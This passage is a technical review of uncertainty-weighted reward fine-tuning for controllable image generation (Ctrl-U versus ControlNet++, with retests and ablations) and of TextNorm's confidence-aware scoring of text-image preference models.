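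with $\mu = 0.1$ up to timestep 400 and $\mu = 0$ beyond it. ControlNet++ gives mask feedback five times that weight, 0.5, but stops at timestep 200. If training draws timesteps evenly from 1,000, about 40% of Ctrl-U's steps include feedback, compared with 20% for ControlNet++.

Ctrl-U needs a threshold because its uncertainty estimate relies on two images that look alike. At high timesteps, the two one-step images can show different things, so comparing their extracted masks reveals little about the reward model. The right threshold is less clear. In *CPO*, a later method for the same task, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe ControlNet++'s images as unrecognizable beyond timestep 200, whereas Konovalova and colleagues saw blur only from about 400.

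### Three pixels

This example uses a mask with three classes, and three pixels where class 1 is correct. The table shows the loss for image 1, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Prediction on image 1 | Prediction on image 2 | $U_1$ | Weight | Consistency loss | After weighting | With $\lambda U_1$ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.027 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
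| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.914 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

When both predictions favor class 1, the loss hardly changes. When they conflict, the calculation is

$$U_1 = 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = -0.195 + 1.109 + 0 = 0.914 ,$$

and the weight is $e^{-0.914} = 0.40$. The reward model is wrong about image 1, and Ctrl-U removes 60% of the resulting consistency loss.

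At the same pixel, image 2 has $U_2 = 1.085$ and a weight of 0.34. Its prediction was right, but its weight is slightly lower than the wrong prediction's because the weight depends only on the two predictions, not on the requested mask. Little useful feedback is lost here, since the consistency loss for image 2 was only 0.36 before weighting.

The check misses an error when the two predictions are identical. Their disagreement is zero, so the weight is 1 and the generator receives the full loss of 2.30 for a correct pixel.

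### Where the loss comes from

*Rectifying Pseudo Label Learning via Uncertainty Estimation for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (Zheng and Yang, 2020) had already used this loss to train segmentation networks. Zhedong Zheng co-authored both papers. In the earlier paper's main experiment, a network trained to segment street scenes from a video game had to be adapted to photographs of real streets, without using any labels for the photographs. A common approach is to train the network on its own predictions for the photographs, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. Most of them are, but with ordinary training the network also learns the wrong ones. Reward fine-tuning has much the same problem, because the image generator learns from the reward model's mistakes.

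Their network has two classifiers. The main one uses the network's deepest layer, and an auxiliary one uses an earlier layer. Designers had originally added auxiliary classifiers to make deep networks easier to train. Zheng and Yang run both on the same photograph, compute the KL divergence $D$ between their predictions, and minimize

$$\exp(-D)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}} + D ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}$ is the loss against the pseudo-label. This is Ctrl-U's formula with $\lambda = 1$. They arrived at it by dividing the error by a variance and adding the variance as a penalty. To avoid dividing by zero, they then replaced one over the variance with $\exp(-\text{variance})$, citing Kendall and Gal.

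Ctrl-U's loss only loosely resembles Kendall and Gal's. Their network outputs the logarithm of the variance, $s$, so $\exp(-s)$ is one over the variance. Since $s$ can be negative, an easy example can receive a weight above 1. Ctrl-U uses a KL divergence, $D$, which is never negative, so $\exp(-D)$ can reduce a weight but never raise it. It's better to think of Ctrl-U's loss as a practical filter than as a probabilistic model of the errors.

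Zheng and Yang tested whether disagreement identifies wrong predictions by averaging $\exp(-D)$ separately over right and wrong ones. The average was 0.977 for right predictions and 0.841 for wrong ones. Among predictions made with more than 95% confidence, where a confidence cutoff would not help, the averages still differed, at 0.990 and 0.933. For comparison, they replaced the auxiliary classifier with a second run of the main classifier with dropout left on. Dropout separated right from wrong predictions about as well as the auxiliary classifier when it switched off 90% of the units, but much worse at 50%.

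Disagreement tends to be higher for wrong predictions, but a typical wrong prediction still keeps most of its weight. Even so, the method raised mIoU on the real street scenes from 48.3 with unweighted pseudo-labels to 50.3, while the best fixed confidence cutoff reached only 48.4. The gains in two other adaptation tests were 1.4 and 0.5 points.

With noisier pseudo-labels from a weaker network, the gain over unweighted training was just 0.6 points, from 46.8 to 47.4. If the method works mainly by ignoring wrong labels, it should have more room to help when labels are noisier, so this result is a little discouraging. Some of the improvement may come from the added $D$, which trains the two classifiers to agree and could make the network more consistent whether or not the labels are right.

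### A disagreement that the generator can change

The pseudo-label method trains two classifiers on fixed photographs, so it reduces $D$ by making the classifiers agree about each photograph. Ctrl-U instead freezes its reward model, so $U$ can fall only if the generator changes its pictures.

The term $\lambda U$ therefore trains the generator to produce two images for which the reward model makes the same prediction. This could be useful, since a bed that the reward model labels as a bed under two different noise draws is probably clearer. However, the term on its own rewards agreement on any class, so it would be just as low if the reward model labelled the bed as a sofa both times.

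The weight also lets the generator lower the consistency loss without making either image fit the mask better, which isn't possible in ControlNet++. If the generator makes images for which the reward model's predictions differ more, $\exp(U)$ grows and the loss shrinks. The added $\lambda U$ is supposed to discourage this. Zhang and colleagues say it is meant to prevent the model from "consistently predicting high uncertainty", but Ctrl-U has no network that predicts uncertainty. In practice, the term penalizes the generator for images that make the reward model's output unstable.

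The algorithm in Zheng and Yang includes a step that fixes the variance $D$ before computing the pseudo-label loss. If $D$ were constant in both the weight and the added term, the added term would not affect the network's parameters, so it could not discourage large variances as intended. Presumably, only the $D$ in the weight is held constant. Ctrl-U's description has no such step, and its formula, taken literally, lets training act on $U$ in both places.

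### Why predict twice

Zhang and colleagues considered but rejected training an auxiliary network to output the uncertainty directly, because such a network tends to overfit and predict either zero uncertainty or the same large value for every image. Predicting twice avoids this problem and needs no additional weights.

This argument is only partly convincing. Kendall and Gal's loss already penalizes variances that are too large or too small for the errors. The worry about overfitting is reasonable, because a network that has memorized its training labels can still predict a variance near zero. But the paper has no experiment comparing Ctrl-U with a learned variance.

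The Ctrl-U paper also lists the pseudo-label method among those that "introduce extra modules" to model uncertainty. This is a strange description, because Zheng and Yang emphasize that they add no modules and reuse a classifier that many segmentation networks already have. Like Ctrl-U, they estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between two predictions, rather than training the classifier to output it.

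A better reason to predict twice is that comparing two predictions requires no true mask. An auxiliary network would have to learn from examples of the reward model's errors on generated images, and nobody knows the true masks of those images. If the requested mask were used instead, the network would learn where the consistency loss tends to be high. It would then assign high uncertainty both where the reward model is unreliable and where the generator often fails to follow the mask, so Ctrl-U would discount the corrections that the generator needs most. Comparing two predictions doesn't fully separate these two causes either.

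### What the disagreement measures

Zhang and colleagues describe $U$ as an indicator of the reward model's "cognitive uncertainty", which seems to mean epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble, every network sees the same image, so any disagreement must come from differences between the networks. Ctrl-U compares one network's predictions for two images, which can disagree only if the images differ.

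For small differences, the change in the extracted condition is roughly

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 \approx J\,(\hat x_0^1 - \hat x_0^2),$$

where $\hat x_0^1$ and $\hat x_0^2$ are the two images and $J$ describes how strongly the reward model's output responds to each pixel. $U$ therefore combines the variation in the generator's images with the reward model's fragility, meaning how easily small changes alter its output. For depth and edges, doubling the difference between the images roughly doubles $U$. For masks it roughly quadruples $U$, because the KL divergence between two similar predictions grows with the square of their difference. As noise increases, the images differ more, so $U$ can rise even if the reward model reads every one of them correctly. At the other extreme, a broken reward model that labelled everything as wall, with the same probabilities each time, would have no disagreement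 at all.

In the three-pixel example, $U$ is 0.914 whether the two predictions conflict because the reward model made a mistake or because the images show different things. Suppose class 1 is a curtain and class 2 is a cabinet. If both images show a curtain and an odd texture in image 1 misleads the reward model, cutting the loss from 2.30 to 0.92 protects the generator from a bad correction. If image 1 really does show a cabinet and image 2 a curtain, the reward model is right both times, and the same cut weakens a correction that the generator needed.

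The two identical predictions of class 2 are just as ambiguous. If both images show a cabinet, the full loss of 2.30 is the right feedback for the generator, but if both show a curtain, it is an error that Ctrl-U does not detect.

Ctrl-U is probably least likely to down-weight valid corrections at low timesteps, where the layout can hardly change. Between timesteps 200 and 400, the range that Ctrl-U adds to ControlNet++, the generator has more freedom, so more of $U$ is likely to reflect real differences between the two images. Valid corrections are also likely to be down-weighted at object borders. If the edge of a table moves by a few pixels between the images, the predictions conflict along that strip even when the reward model traces both edges perfectly.

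The direct evidence that $U$ finds bad feedback is a set of example pictures in which regions of high disagreement overlap considerably with regions where the reward model is wrong. These pictures make the idea plausible but don't show how often the two coincide. The pseudo-label paper reports averages for right and wrong predictions, but Zhang and colleagues do not. Computing those averages would require human masks for a sample of generated images. A simpler check would be to run a second, separately trained reward model on image 1 alone and compare the disagreement between the two networks with $U$. Variation in the generator could not cause that disagreement, so the comparison would indicate how much of $U$ comes from such variation.

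Even when both images are correct, comparing two predictions catches occasional errors much more reliably than persistent ones. Suppose both images show the curtain correctly, and the reward model misreads it in a fraction $q$ of the images that the generator makes from this photograph, independently each time. When it misreads image 1, it reads image 2 correctly with probability $1-q$, so 90% of its errors lead to disagreement if $q$ is 0.1, but only 10% do if $q$ is 0.9. An error that it makes every time never leads to disagreement. Persistent errors are probably also the most harmful, because they don't cancel out during training.

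## What Ctrl-U's results show, and which part of the loss produces them

Ctrl-U scores better than ControlNet++ on all five benchmarks in its paper, but the experiments don't make clear why. Ctrl-U gives feedback less weight where two predictions disagree, adds a loss term that trains the predictions to agree, and applies feedback up to timestep 400 instead of 200. Zhang and colleagues credit the weighting, but their results suggest that the other two changes matter more.

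### The published gains

The generator is ControlNet on Stable Diffusion 1.5, as in ControlNet++. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it until it stopped improving, then trained it with the uncertainty-weighted reward for 10,000 iterations on eight A100 GPUs. For testing, they generated four sets of images with 20 denoising steps per image and averaged the scores.

| Condition | Measure | ControlNet | ControlNet++ | Ctrl-U | FID, ControlNet++ → Ctrl-U |
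|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, ADE20K | mIoU | 32.55 | 43.64 | 46.49 | 29.49 → 28.61 |
| Mask, COCO-Stuff | mIoU | 27.46 | 34.56 | 49.91 | 19.29 → 15.79 |
| Depth map | RMSE (lower is better) | 35.90 | 28.32 | 25.86 | 16.66 → 15.48 |
| HED edges | SSIM | 0.7621 | 0.8097 | 0.8401 | 15.01 → 11.59 |
| Line art | SSIM | 0.7054 | 0.8399 | 0.8488 | 13.88 → 11.99 |

Ctrl-U reports its ADE20K gain as 6.53%, a relative figure (2.85 points divided by 43.64). ControlNet++'s "11.1%" for the same dataset is an absolute difference, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

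The ControlNet and ControlNet++ scores in this table exactly match those in Li and colleagues' paper. Zhang and colleagues say they generated the competing images with public code, but new images would be unlikely to reproduce every digit, so they probably copied these scores. If so, any difference between the two groups' training or evaluation also affects the apparent gain. Zhang and colleagues also say they used the same hyperparameters as ControlNet++, but their timestep threshold is 400 instead of 200 and their weight on mask feedback is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

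ADE20K is the most trustworthy benchmark here, as it was for ControlNet++, because the network used for evaluation, Mask2Former, differs from the reward model. The paper lists Mask2Former's mIoU on ADE20K as 56.01. If we treat that as the ceiling, Ctrl-U closes about 23% of the gap that ControlNet++ left. The edge gains are the least trustworthy because the same network supplies the reward and measures the result, and the depth gains again fall in between.

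CLIP score measures how well an image matches its text prompt, and the methods have similar scores. Zhang and colleagues re-measured it for ControlNet++ and got lower values than Li and colleagues had published, for example 30.02 instead of 32.09 on depth. Ctrl-U scores higher than the re-measured values on all five benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.70 points. Compared with the published values, it is lower on three benchmarks, equal on one and higher only on COCO-Stuff, where the published 13.13 looks like a misprint. The Ctrl-U paper also reports two different CLIP scores for its ADE20K model, 31.26 in the main results and 30.89 in the ablations, although the mIoU and FID are identical.

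In the human study, 20 people ranked images from five methods. Ctrl-U got 72.5% for matching the condition, 56.2% for image quality and 50% for matching the text, while ControlNet++ got 7.5%, 10% and 27.5%. These can't be simple shares of first choices, because the percentages across the five methods add up to 106, 110 and 120 on the three criteria. ControlNet++ also did surprisingly little better than plain ControlNet at matching the condition, 7.5% against 6.2%, when annotators in Li and colleagues' study preferred it by a wide margin. This may be partly because a method that usually ranks second gets few first places. The study supports a preference for Ctrl-U's images, but its percentages are a poor measure of the size of that preference.

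### The outlier on COCO-Stuff

COCO-Stuff is another dataset of photographs with segmentation masks, about six times as large as ADE20K. Ctrl-U's gain there is 15.35 points, more than five times its gain on ADE20K.

The uncertainty estimate could explain the larger gain on COCO-Stuff if the reward model makes many more mistakes there, leaving more to correct. But Zheng and Yang's pseudo-label experiments, which used the same loss, showed a smaller gain when the labels were noisier, so a fivefold increase in the gain would be surprising.

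The score is also suspiciously high in absolute terms. Wizwand's benchmark listing *COCOStuff* gives 48.8 as the best mIoU of any segmentation network on a standard set of real COCO-Stuff validation photographs, though such listings are often incomplete. A segmentation network would normally do worse on generated images than on real ones, as it does on ADE20K. Reward training could in principle make images easier to segment than photographs, but it seems at least as likely that the evaluations differ, and they may treat classes or unlabelled pixels differently. The paper reports the accuracy of its segmentation networks only on ADE20K and does not identify the ones it used for COCO-Stuff.

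A change in evaluation would not explain why FID also fell by 3.5 points, but a difference in the first stage of training might. The public ControlNet for masks was trained on ADE20K and COCO-Stuff together, although the two datasets use different masks. According to a copy of ControlNet++'s instructions in Trendshift's *AI prompts*, the model therefore needs ordinary fine-tuning on each dataset before the reward stage. If Zhang and colleagues trained longer or better in that first stage, their generator would have started the reward stage with better scores, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the uncertainty term.

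The COCO-Stuff result is weak evidence for uncertainty weighting without two measurements that would settle most of the question. The first is the mIoU of Ctrl-U's generator just before reward training. The second is the score of the released ControlNet++ weights under Ctrl-U's evaluation, which should be near 34.56 if the two papers' evaluations match.

### What the gradient does

The loss itself gives some idea of where the gains could come from. At one pixel of one image, write $L$ for the consistency loss and $U$ for the disagreement. Ctrl-U minimizes

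$$F = L\,e^{-U} + \lambda U .$$

Both $L$ and $U$ depend on the generated images, so both change when the generator's weights change. The product rule gives

$$\nabla F = e^{-U}\,\nabla L - L\,e^{-U}\,\nabla U + \lambda\,\nabla U = e^{-U}\,\nabla L + \big(\lambda - L\,e^{-U}\big)\nabla U .$$

The first term is ordinary feedback with a reduced weight. The second term lowers the disagreement when the weighted loss $L e^{-U}$ is smaller than $\lambda$ and raises it when the weighted loss is larger.

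This derivation assumes that training doesn't hold $U$ constant, and nothing in the published equations indicates that it does. SURE, a later method, instead detaches the weight, so training treats it as a fixed number. With $e^{-U}$ detached, the gradient becomes $e^{-U}\nabla L + \lambda\nabla U$, and raising the disagreement never lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues remark that a constant $U$ would make the gradient identical to that of the original consistency loss, but it would still be smaller by the factor $e^{-U}$.

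With $\lambda = 1$ and predictions that nearly agree, the sign changes at $L = 1$, where the reward model gives the requested class a probability of 0.37. Training pushes the two predictions together when the probability is higher than that, as it presumably is for most pixels, and apart when it is lower. If the predictions are identical, $U$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so training pushes them neither way, but any small difference starts a push.

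The next table gives the combined loss for both images at a pixel that the mask labels class 1. A correct prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a wrong one puts 0.8 on class 2 or class 3 and 0.1 on each of the remaining two classes.

| Predictions on the two images | No uncertainty term | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, same class | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Both wrong, different classes | 4.61 | 3.99 | 1.37 |
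| One right, one wrong | 2.66 | 3.04 | 1.24 |
| Both right | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Without an uncertainty term, the loss is the same whether two images contain different mistakes or the same one. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 13% lower when the mistakes differ, although neither image fits the mask any better. With $\lambda = 0.1$, making the mistakes differ lowers the loss almost as much as correcting one of the images. A generator trained this way could lower its loss by making its images depend more on the random noise.

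For a fixed $L$ above $\lambda$, the loss is lowest at $U = \ln(L/\lambda)$, where the weight equals $\lambda/L$. A confidently rejected pixel with $L = 2.30$ would then have a weight of 0.43 if $\lambda$ is 1, 0.04 if it is 0.1, and 0.02 if it is 0.05. A small $\lambda$ therefore lets the generator nearly switch off the feedback at the pixels where $L$ is largest.

Depth maps and edges behave differently because their consistency loss is a squared error, which can't exceed 1 if values run from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the coefficient on $\nabla U$ is then never negative, and the agreement term usually dominates. Suppose the requested depth is 0.50 and the reward model extracts 0.60 from one image and 0.55 from the other. The disagreement is 0.05, so the weight is 0.95 and barely reduces the squared error. The weighted squared error pulls the first prediction down toward 0.50 with a gradient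 of 0.19, while the agreement terms in the two losses together pull it toward 0.55 with a gradient of about 2. The agreement terms also push the second prediction up toward 0.60, away from the requested depth, about twenty times as strongly as the squared error pulls it down.

That isn't necessarily harmful. The pulls toward agreement cancel in the average of the two predictions, so the average still moves toward the requested depth. Agreement can also lower the measured error directly, because a prediction's expected squared error equals the squared error of its average plus its variance over noise draws. A generator that varies less between draws will therefore have a lower RMSE even if training never identifies any bad feedback. On this account, Ctrl-U's depth and edge results provide little evidence about uncertainty weighting.

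### The ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran four ablations on ADE20K. Each varies one setting around the same default run, which has a mIoU of 46.49 and an FID of 28.61. If that run turned out well by chance, the default would look better than the other settings in all four ablations. Averaging results over four sets of generated images doesn't correct for this, because the sets come from one trained model.

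The ablation of the timestep gap gives a rough idea of how much luck matters:

| Gap between the two timesteps | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 45.33 | 46.49 | 46.72 | 45.94 | 45.11 | 44.88 |
| FID | 29.01 | 28.61 | 29.01 | 29.81 | 29.10 | 28.94 |

Even a gap of nine timesteps makes the images differ only slightly more than separate noise draws already do. From timestep 200 to 209, the factor on the photograph falls only from 0.812 to 0.797. These six models are therefore close to six repeats of one experiment, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores at long gaps to images that differ too much. The models' mIoU averages 45.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.8, and their FID averages 29.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

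All six Ctrl-U runs beat ControlNet++'s mIoU of 43.64 on ADE20K, by about 2.1 points on average, so the gain probably isn't luck, although the default run may overstate it a little. In the same comparison, the FID gain shrinks to 0.4 points, which is no larger than the variation between runs.

The strength of the added term, $\lambda$, matters more:

| $\lambda$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
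| mIoU | 43.06 | 43.47 | 46.49 |
| FID | 30.15 | 30.60 | 28.61 |

If training treated $U$ as a constant everywhere, $\lambda U$ would have no gradient, and changing $\lambda$ could not affect the generator. A difference of more than 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the $\lambda U$ term must have affected the generator. It is still unclear whether the weight $e^{-U}$ was detached.

The two runs with a small $\lambda$ still reduce the weight of disputed feedback and apply feedback up to timestep 400, yet both score slightly below ControlNet++. So in these runs, weighting over the wider range brought no benefit without a strong agreement term. The agreement term may produce most of Ctrl-U's gain. Alternatively, the weighting may help, but a small $\lambda$ may let the generator cancel the feedback by raising the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues report "excessively high uncertainty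 values" when $\lambda$ is low. That fits the second explanation, but also the first, because disagreement would stay high if little was pushing it down.

Ctrl-U also says that a large $\lambda$ would suppress the effect of the uncertainty, and that $\lambda = 1$ is the best balance. The ablation tests no value above 1, so it doesn't show where the benefit stops.

### Most of the gain comes with the wider range

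ControlNet++ applies its feedback up to timestep 200. With the same limit, Ctrl-U loses nearly all of its advantage:

| Feedback up to timestep | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 43.82 | 43.89 | 46.49 | 46.72 | 47.92 | 50.11 |
| FID | 29.70 | 30.34 | 28.61 | 31.04 | 32.98 | 34.21 |

With the timestep range capped at 200, Ctrl-U is 0.18 points better than ControlNet++ on mIoU and 0.21 points worse on FID, both well within the variation between runs. The two methods still weight the feedback differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but it is the closest in the paper. Of Ctrl-U's 2.85-point mIoU gain on ADE20K, 2.67 points appear only when the range is extended to 400.

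A reasonable defense of Ctrl-U is that its wider timestep range might be usable only because it discounts unreliable feedback. Feedback is less reliable at higher timesteps, so the discount should help most there. Testing this would require training ControlNet++ up to timestep 400 on ADE20K, and the ablations don't include that run.

The runs above 400 are evidence against a strong version of that defense. At 700, mIoU reaches 50.11, but FID rises to 34.21, worse than the 33.28 of ControlNet with no reward. Konovalova and colleagues saw the same pattern on depth maps when they extended an unweighted reward to high timesteps. If the weights removed most bad feedback, a wide range should raise FID less than this. The agreement term may even contribute to the rise. Two heavily noised copies of a photograph are compatible with quite different pictures, and a strong push toward agreement discourages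 that variety, which would tend to raise FID.

The ablation of the overall weight on the feedback, $\mu_0$, shows a similar trade-off. Values of 0.05, 0.1 and 1 give mIoU of 42.37, 46.49 and 49.48, and FID of 30.16, 28.61 and 30.89. Stronger feedback improves the measured fit but eventually worsens image quality. Because $\mu_0$ multiplies both parts of the uncertainty loss, this ablation can't show which part matters. But since the weight affects the results, ControlNet++ needs its own tuning of weight and range before the difference between the two methods can be attributed to uncertainty.

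Ctrl-U explicitly compares training with and without uncertainty only once, and it shows only example images. The generator trained with uncertainty produces better-looking images, and the reward model extracts more accurate masks from them. But the agreement term trains the generator to produce images from which the reward model extracts consistent masks, so we would expect cleaner masks even if the uncertainty weighting had no effect.

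### A retest with matched settings

Konovalova and colleagues retrained ControlNet++ and Ctrl-U under identical settings as baselines for their method, InnerControl. InnerControl keeps the ordinary reward and adds a second loss, which compares the requested condition with one that a small network predicts from the generator's internal features. The added loss can work at high timesteps because it doesn't rely on the blurry one-step image.

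| Condition | Measure | Reward up to timestep | ControlNet++ | Ctrl-U | InnerControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, ADE20K | mIoU | 200 | 38.08 | 36.95 | 40.22 |
| | FID | | 39.04 | 35.00 | 37.65 |
| Depth map | RMSE | 400 | 27.63 | 26.50 | 26.09 |
| | FID | | 18.59 | 18.67 | 18.29 |
| HED edges | SSIM | 400 | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.826 |
| | FID | | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Line art | SSIM | 200 | 0.840 | 0.810 | 0.850 |
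| | FID | | 13.2 | 12.5 | 13.5 |

Ctrl-U follows the condition better than ControlNet++ only on depth. On HED edges, its published lead of 0.030 disappears once both methods use feedback up to timestep 400. On masks, it falls behind by 1.13 points, though this is a hard test for Ctrl-U because the reward stops at timestep 200, and its own ablation found no clear gain there either. The mask models also had only 5,000 iterations of reward training. Konovalova and colleagues list one set of feedback weights, taken from ControlNet++, so they may not have used the weights Ctrl-U's developers chose. For masks, that would mean a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

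Ctrl-U's results are stronger on FID, which improves by 4 points on masks and 0.7 on line art. But weakening the feedback could improve FID by distorting the images less, even if the method weakens the wrong feedback. A fair check would be to lower ControlNet++'s feedback weight until its mIoU matched Ctrl-U's, and then compare FID.

The depth comparison is the most informative because it comes close to the run that the Ctrl-U paper lacks. In Konovalova and colleagues' experiments, widening the range of the ordinary reward from 200 to 400 lowered RMSE from 29.66 to 27.63, and Ctrl-U lowered it further to 26.50. The wider range therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement, and the rest of Ctrl-U, including the second image per photograph, accounts for the other third. The agreement term is the more likely source of that third because the weight barely changes for depth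 maps.

Adding InnerControl's second loss reduced depth RMSE from 26.5 to 25.4 for Ctrl-U and from 27.6 to 26.1 for ControlNet++. The improvement from Ctrl-U therefore overlaps only partly with the improvement from better feedback at high timesteps. Ctrl-U with the added loss had the lowest RMSE of the three pipelines tested.

Ctrl-U's depth advantage may also depend partly on which network measures the RMSE. In Konovalova and colleagues' FLUX.1 test with Depth Anything V2, the unrelated depth network, InnerControl's second loss alone reached an RMSE of 28.9. Adding the ordinary reward worsened it to 31.5, even though the reward improved the score from a network in its own family. They did not repeat this check for Ctrl-U.

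### The missing runs

A convincing test would keep everything in Ctrl-U's default setup, including the two images per photograph, the threshold of 400 and the feedback weight of 0.1, and change only the uncertainty loss. Six versions would be enough:

| Version | Loss for each image | What it would help to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $L$ | the wider range and the second image |
| Weight only | $e^{-U}L$, with the weight detached | down-weighting |
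| Shuffled weight | the same weights, randomly reassigned among pixels | whether $U$ finds the right pixels |
| Agreement only | $L + \lambda U$ | the agreement term |
| Both, detached | $e^{-U}L + \lambda U$, with the weight detached | whether the two parts help each other |
| Full gradient | the published formula, with nothing detached | the incentive to raise disagreement |

The shuffled version matters because down-weighting also reduces the total amount of feedback, and $\mu_0$ alone can change the results by several points. If random weights with the same average did as well as the real ones, the uncertainty estimate would contribute nothing. Comparing the last two versions would show whether the generator exploits the loophole in the published loss.

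Three repeats of each version would require 18 training runs. Konovalova and colleagues report that each training took about six hours on eight H100 GPUs. If we allow twice that for the second image, the whole test would take about nine days on one eight-GPU machine.

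## TextNorm: confidence from altered prompts and from several reward models

Ctrl-U compares predictions pixel by pixel, which isn't possible with a preference model because it returns a single number. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, ICLR 2024) introduces TextNorm, which estimates how far to trust that number by scoring the same picture against altered prompts and using more than one preference model. The paper also presents a benchmark that measures how often preference models are wrong.

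### How often preference models are wrong

The benchmark, TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), has 550 prompts. Of these, 150 ask for one to six of an object ("three deer"), and 300 ask for two different objects ("a cat and a dog"). The remaining 100, called the comprehensive set, come mostly from existing prompt collections and cover colors, styles, positions and written text, among other things. Kim and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 27,500 in total. Three people marked each image as a good or bad match for its prompt, and the majority vote became the image's label. Only 41.6% of the images were labeled good matches.

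Kim and colleagues then scored the images with four models. CLIP and BLIP-2 were trained on images and their captions, and they score an image by its similarity to the text. ImageReward and PickScore are models of this kind with further training on human preferences. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing gives 0.5. They computed AUROC for each prompt separately and averaged the results, which is appropriate because methods such as GRPO also compare images made for the same prompt.

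| Prompts | CLIP | BLIP-2 | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Counting | 0.595 | 0.565 | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Two objects | 0.717 | 0.613 | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |

Preference training helped on all three sets, but on counting prompts PickScore still ranks a bad image above a good one about 27% of the time. Most of these errors come from prompts that ask for larger numbers of objects. The averages below use the AUROC that Kim and colleagues published for each counting prompt.

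| Objects requested | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Four | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Five | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Six | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

ImageReward is little better than guessing on prompts with four or more objects, and PickScore is not much better than guessing on prompts with five or six. TextNorm helps most on these prompts. It does worse than both on single-object prompts, but this may not mean much. Kim and colleagues left out three of the 25 single-object prompts because each prompt's images all had the same label, and the other prompts probably have very few bad images, so the score depends on only a few images.

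Different models can also make the same mistake. For "a book and a teddy bear", all four scored a picture that people had rejected higher than one they had accepted, so averaging the four scores could not have corrected the mistake. Kim and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

These are 2024 results, and newer preference models have partly replaced the ones tested. Two of these, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, build on vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). *HPSv3* (2025) reports that its model picks the image people preferred in 76.9% of pairs from the paper's own test set, compared with 65.6% for PickScore and 58.6% for ImageReward. On PickScore's test set, HPSv3's lead over PickScore is smaller, at 72.8% to 70.5%. The training pipeline in *MammothModa2* (2025) combines HPSv3 and UnifiedReward with a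 text reader, a general vision-language model and other scorers.

Newer reward models can still be unreliable. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports accuracies of 59.4% for HPSv3, 59.8% for UnifiedReward and 57.4% for PickScore on image pairs unlike their training data, where guessing would get 50%. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, reached 70.8%. Training an image generator to maximize a newer reward model's score can also make its pictures fit their prompts less well. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps with HPSv3 as the only reward. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while the fit to the prompt fell by about 14%. They measured fit with a checklist of yes/no questions about each picture, answered by a vision-language model that had agreed with a human annotator 91.9% of the time.

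Generators have also changed since 2024. According to *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025), ImageReward and PickScore tend to score a plain image that shows only what the prompt asks for above a richer one. They can therefore improve an older generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 but make Stable Diffusion 3.5 worse.

### Scoring the picture against rival prompts

TextNorm scores a picture $y$ against its true prompt $x_0$ and against $m$ rival prompts $x_1,\dots,x_m$, which have similar wording but a different meaning. For "a photo of two dogs", the rivals might be "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". A softmax turns the scores into a number between 0 and 1:

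$$r^X(x_0,y) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x_0,y)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(r(x_0,y)/\tau\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(r(x_j,y)/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a gap between scores matters.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and a picture scores 1.2 on the true prompt and 1.1 and 0.2 on two altered prompts. The three exponentials are 11.02, 9.03 and 1.49, so TextNorm returns $11.02/21.54 = 0.51$. If the picture had scored 0.1 and 0.2 on the altered prompts, TextNorm would return 0.80. The original reward is 1.2 in both cases, but in the first the picture scores almost as high on a wrong prompt as on the true one.

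For a given prompt, the formula ranks pictures by

$$r(x_0,y) - \tau\ln\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\big(r(x_j,y)/\tau\big),$$

which is the true-prompt score minus a smoothed maximum of the rival scores. Anything that raises all the scores equally cancels out. If a dramatic sunset adds 0.5 to a picture's score whatever the prompt, the scores in the first example become 1.7, 1.6 and 0.7, and the result is still 0.51. This closes off one way of inflating the reward. It also removes much of the incentive to keep pictures attractive.

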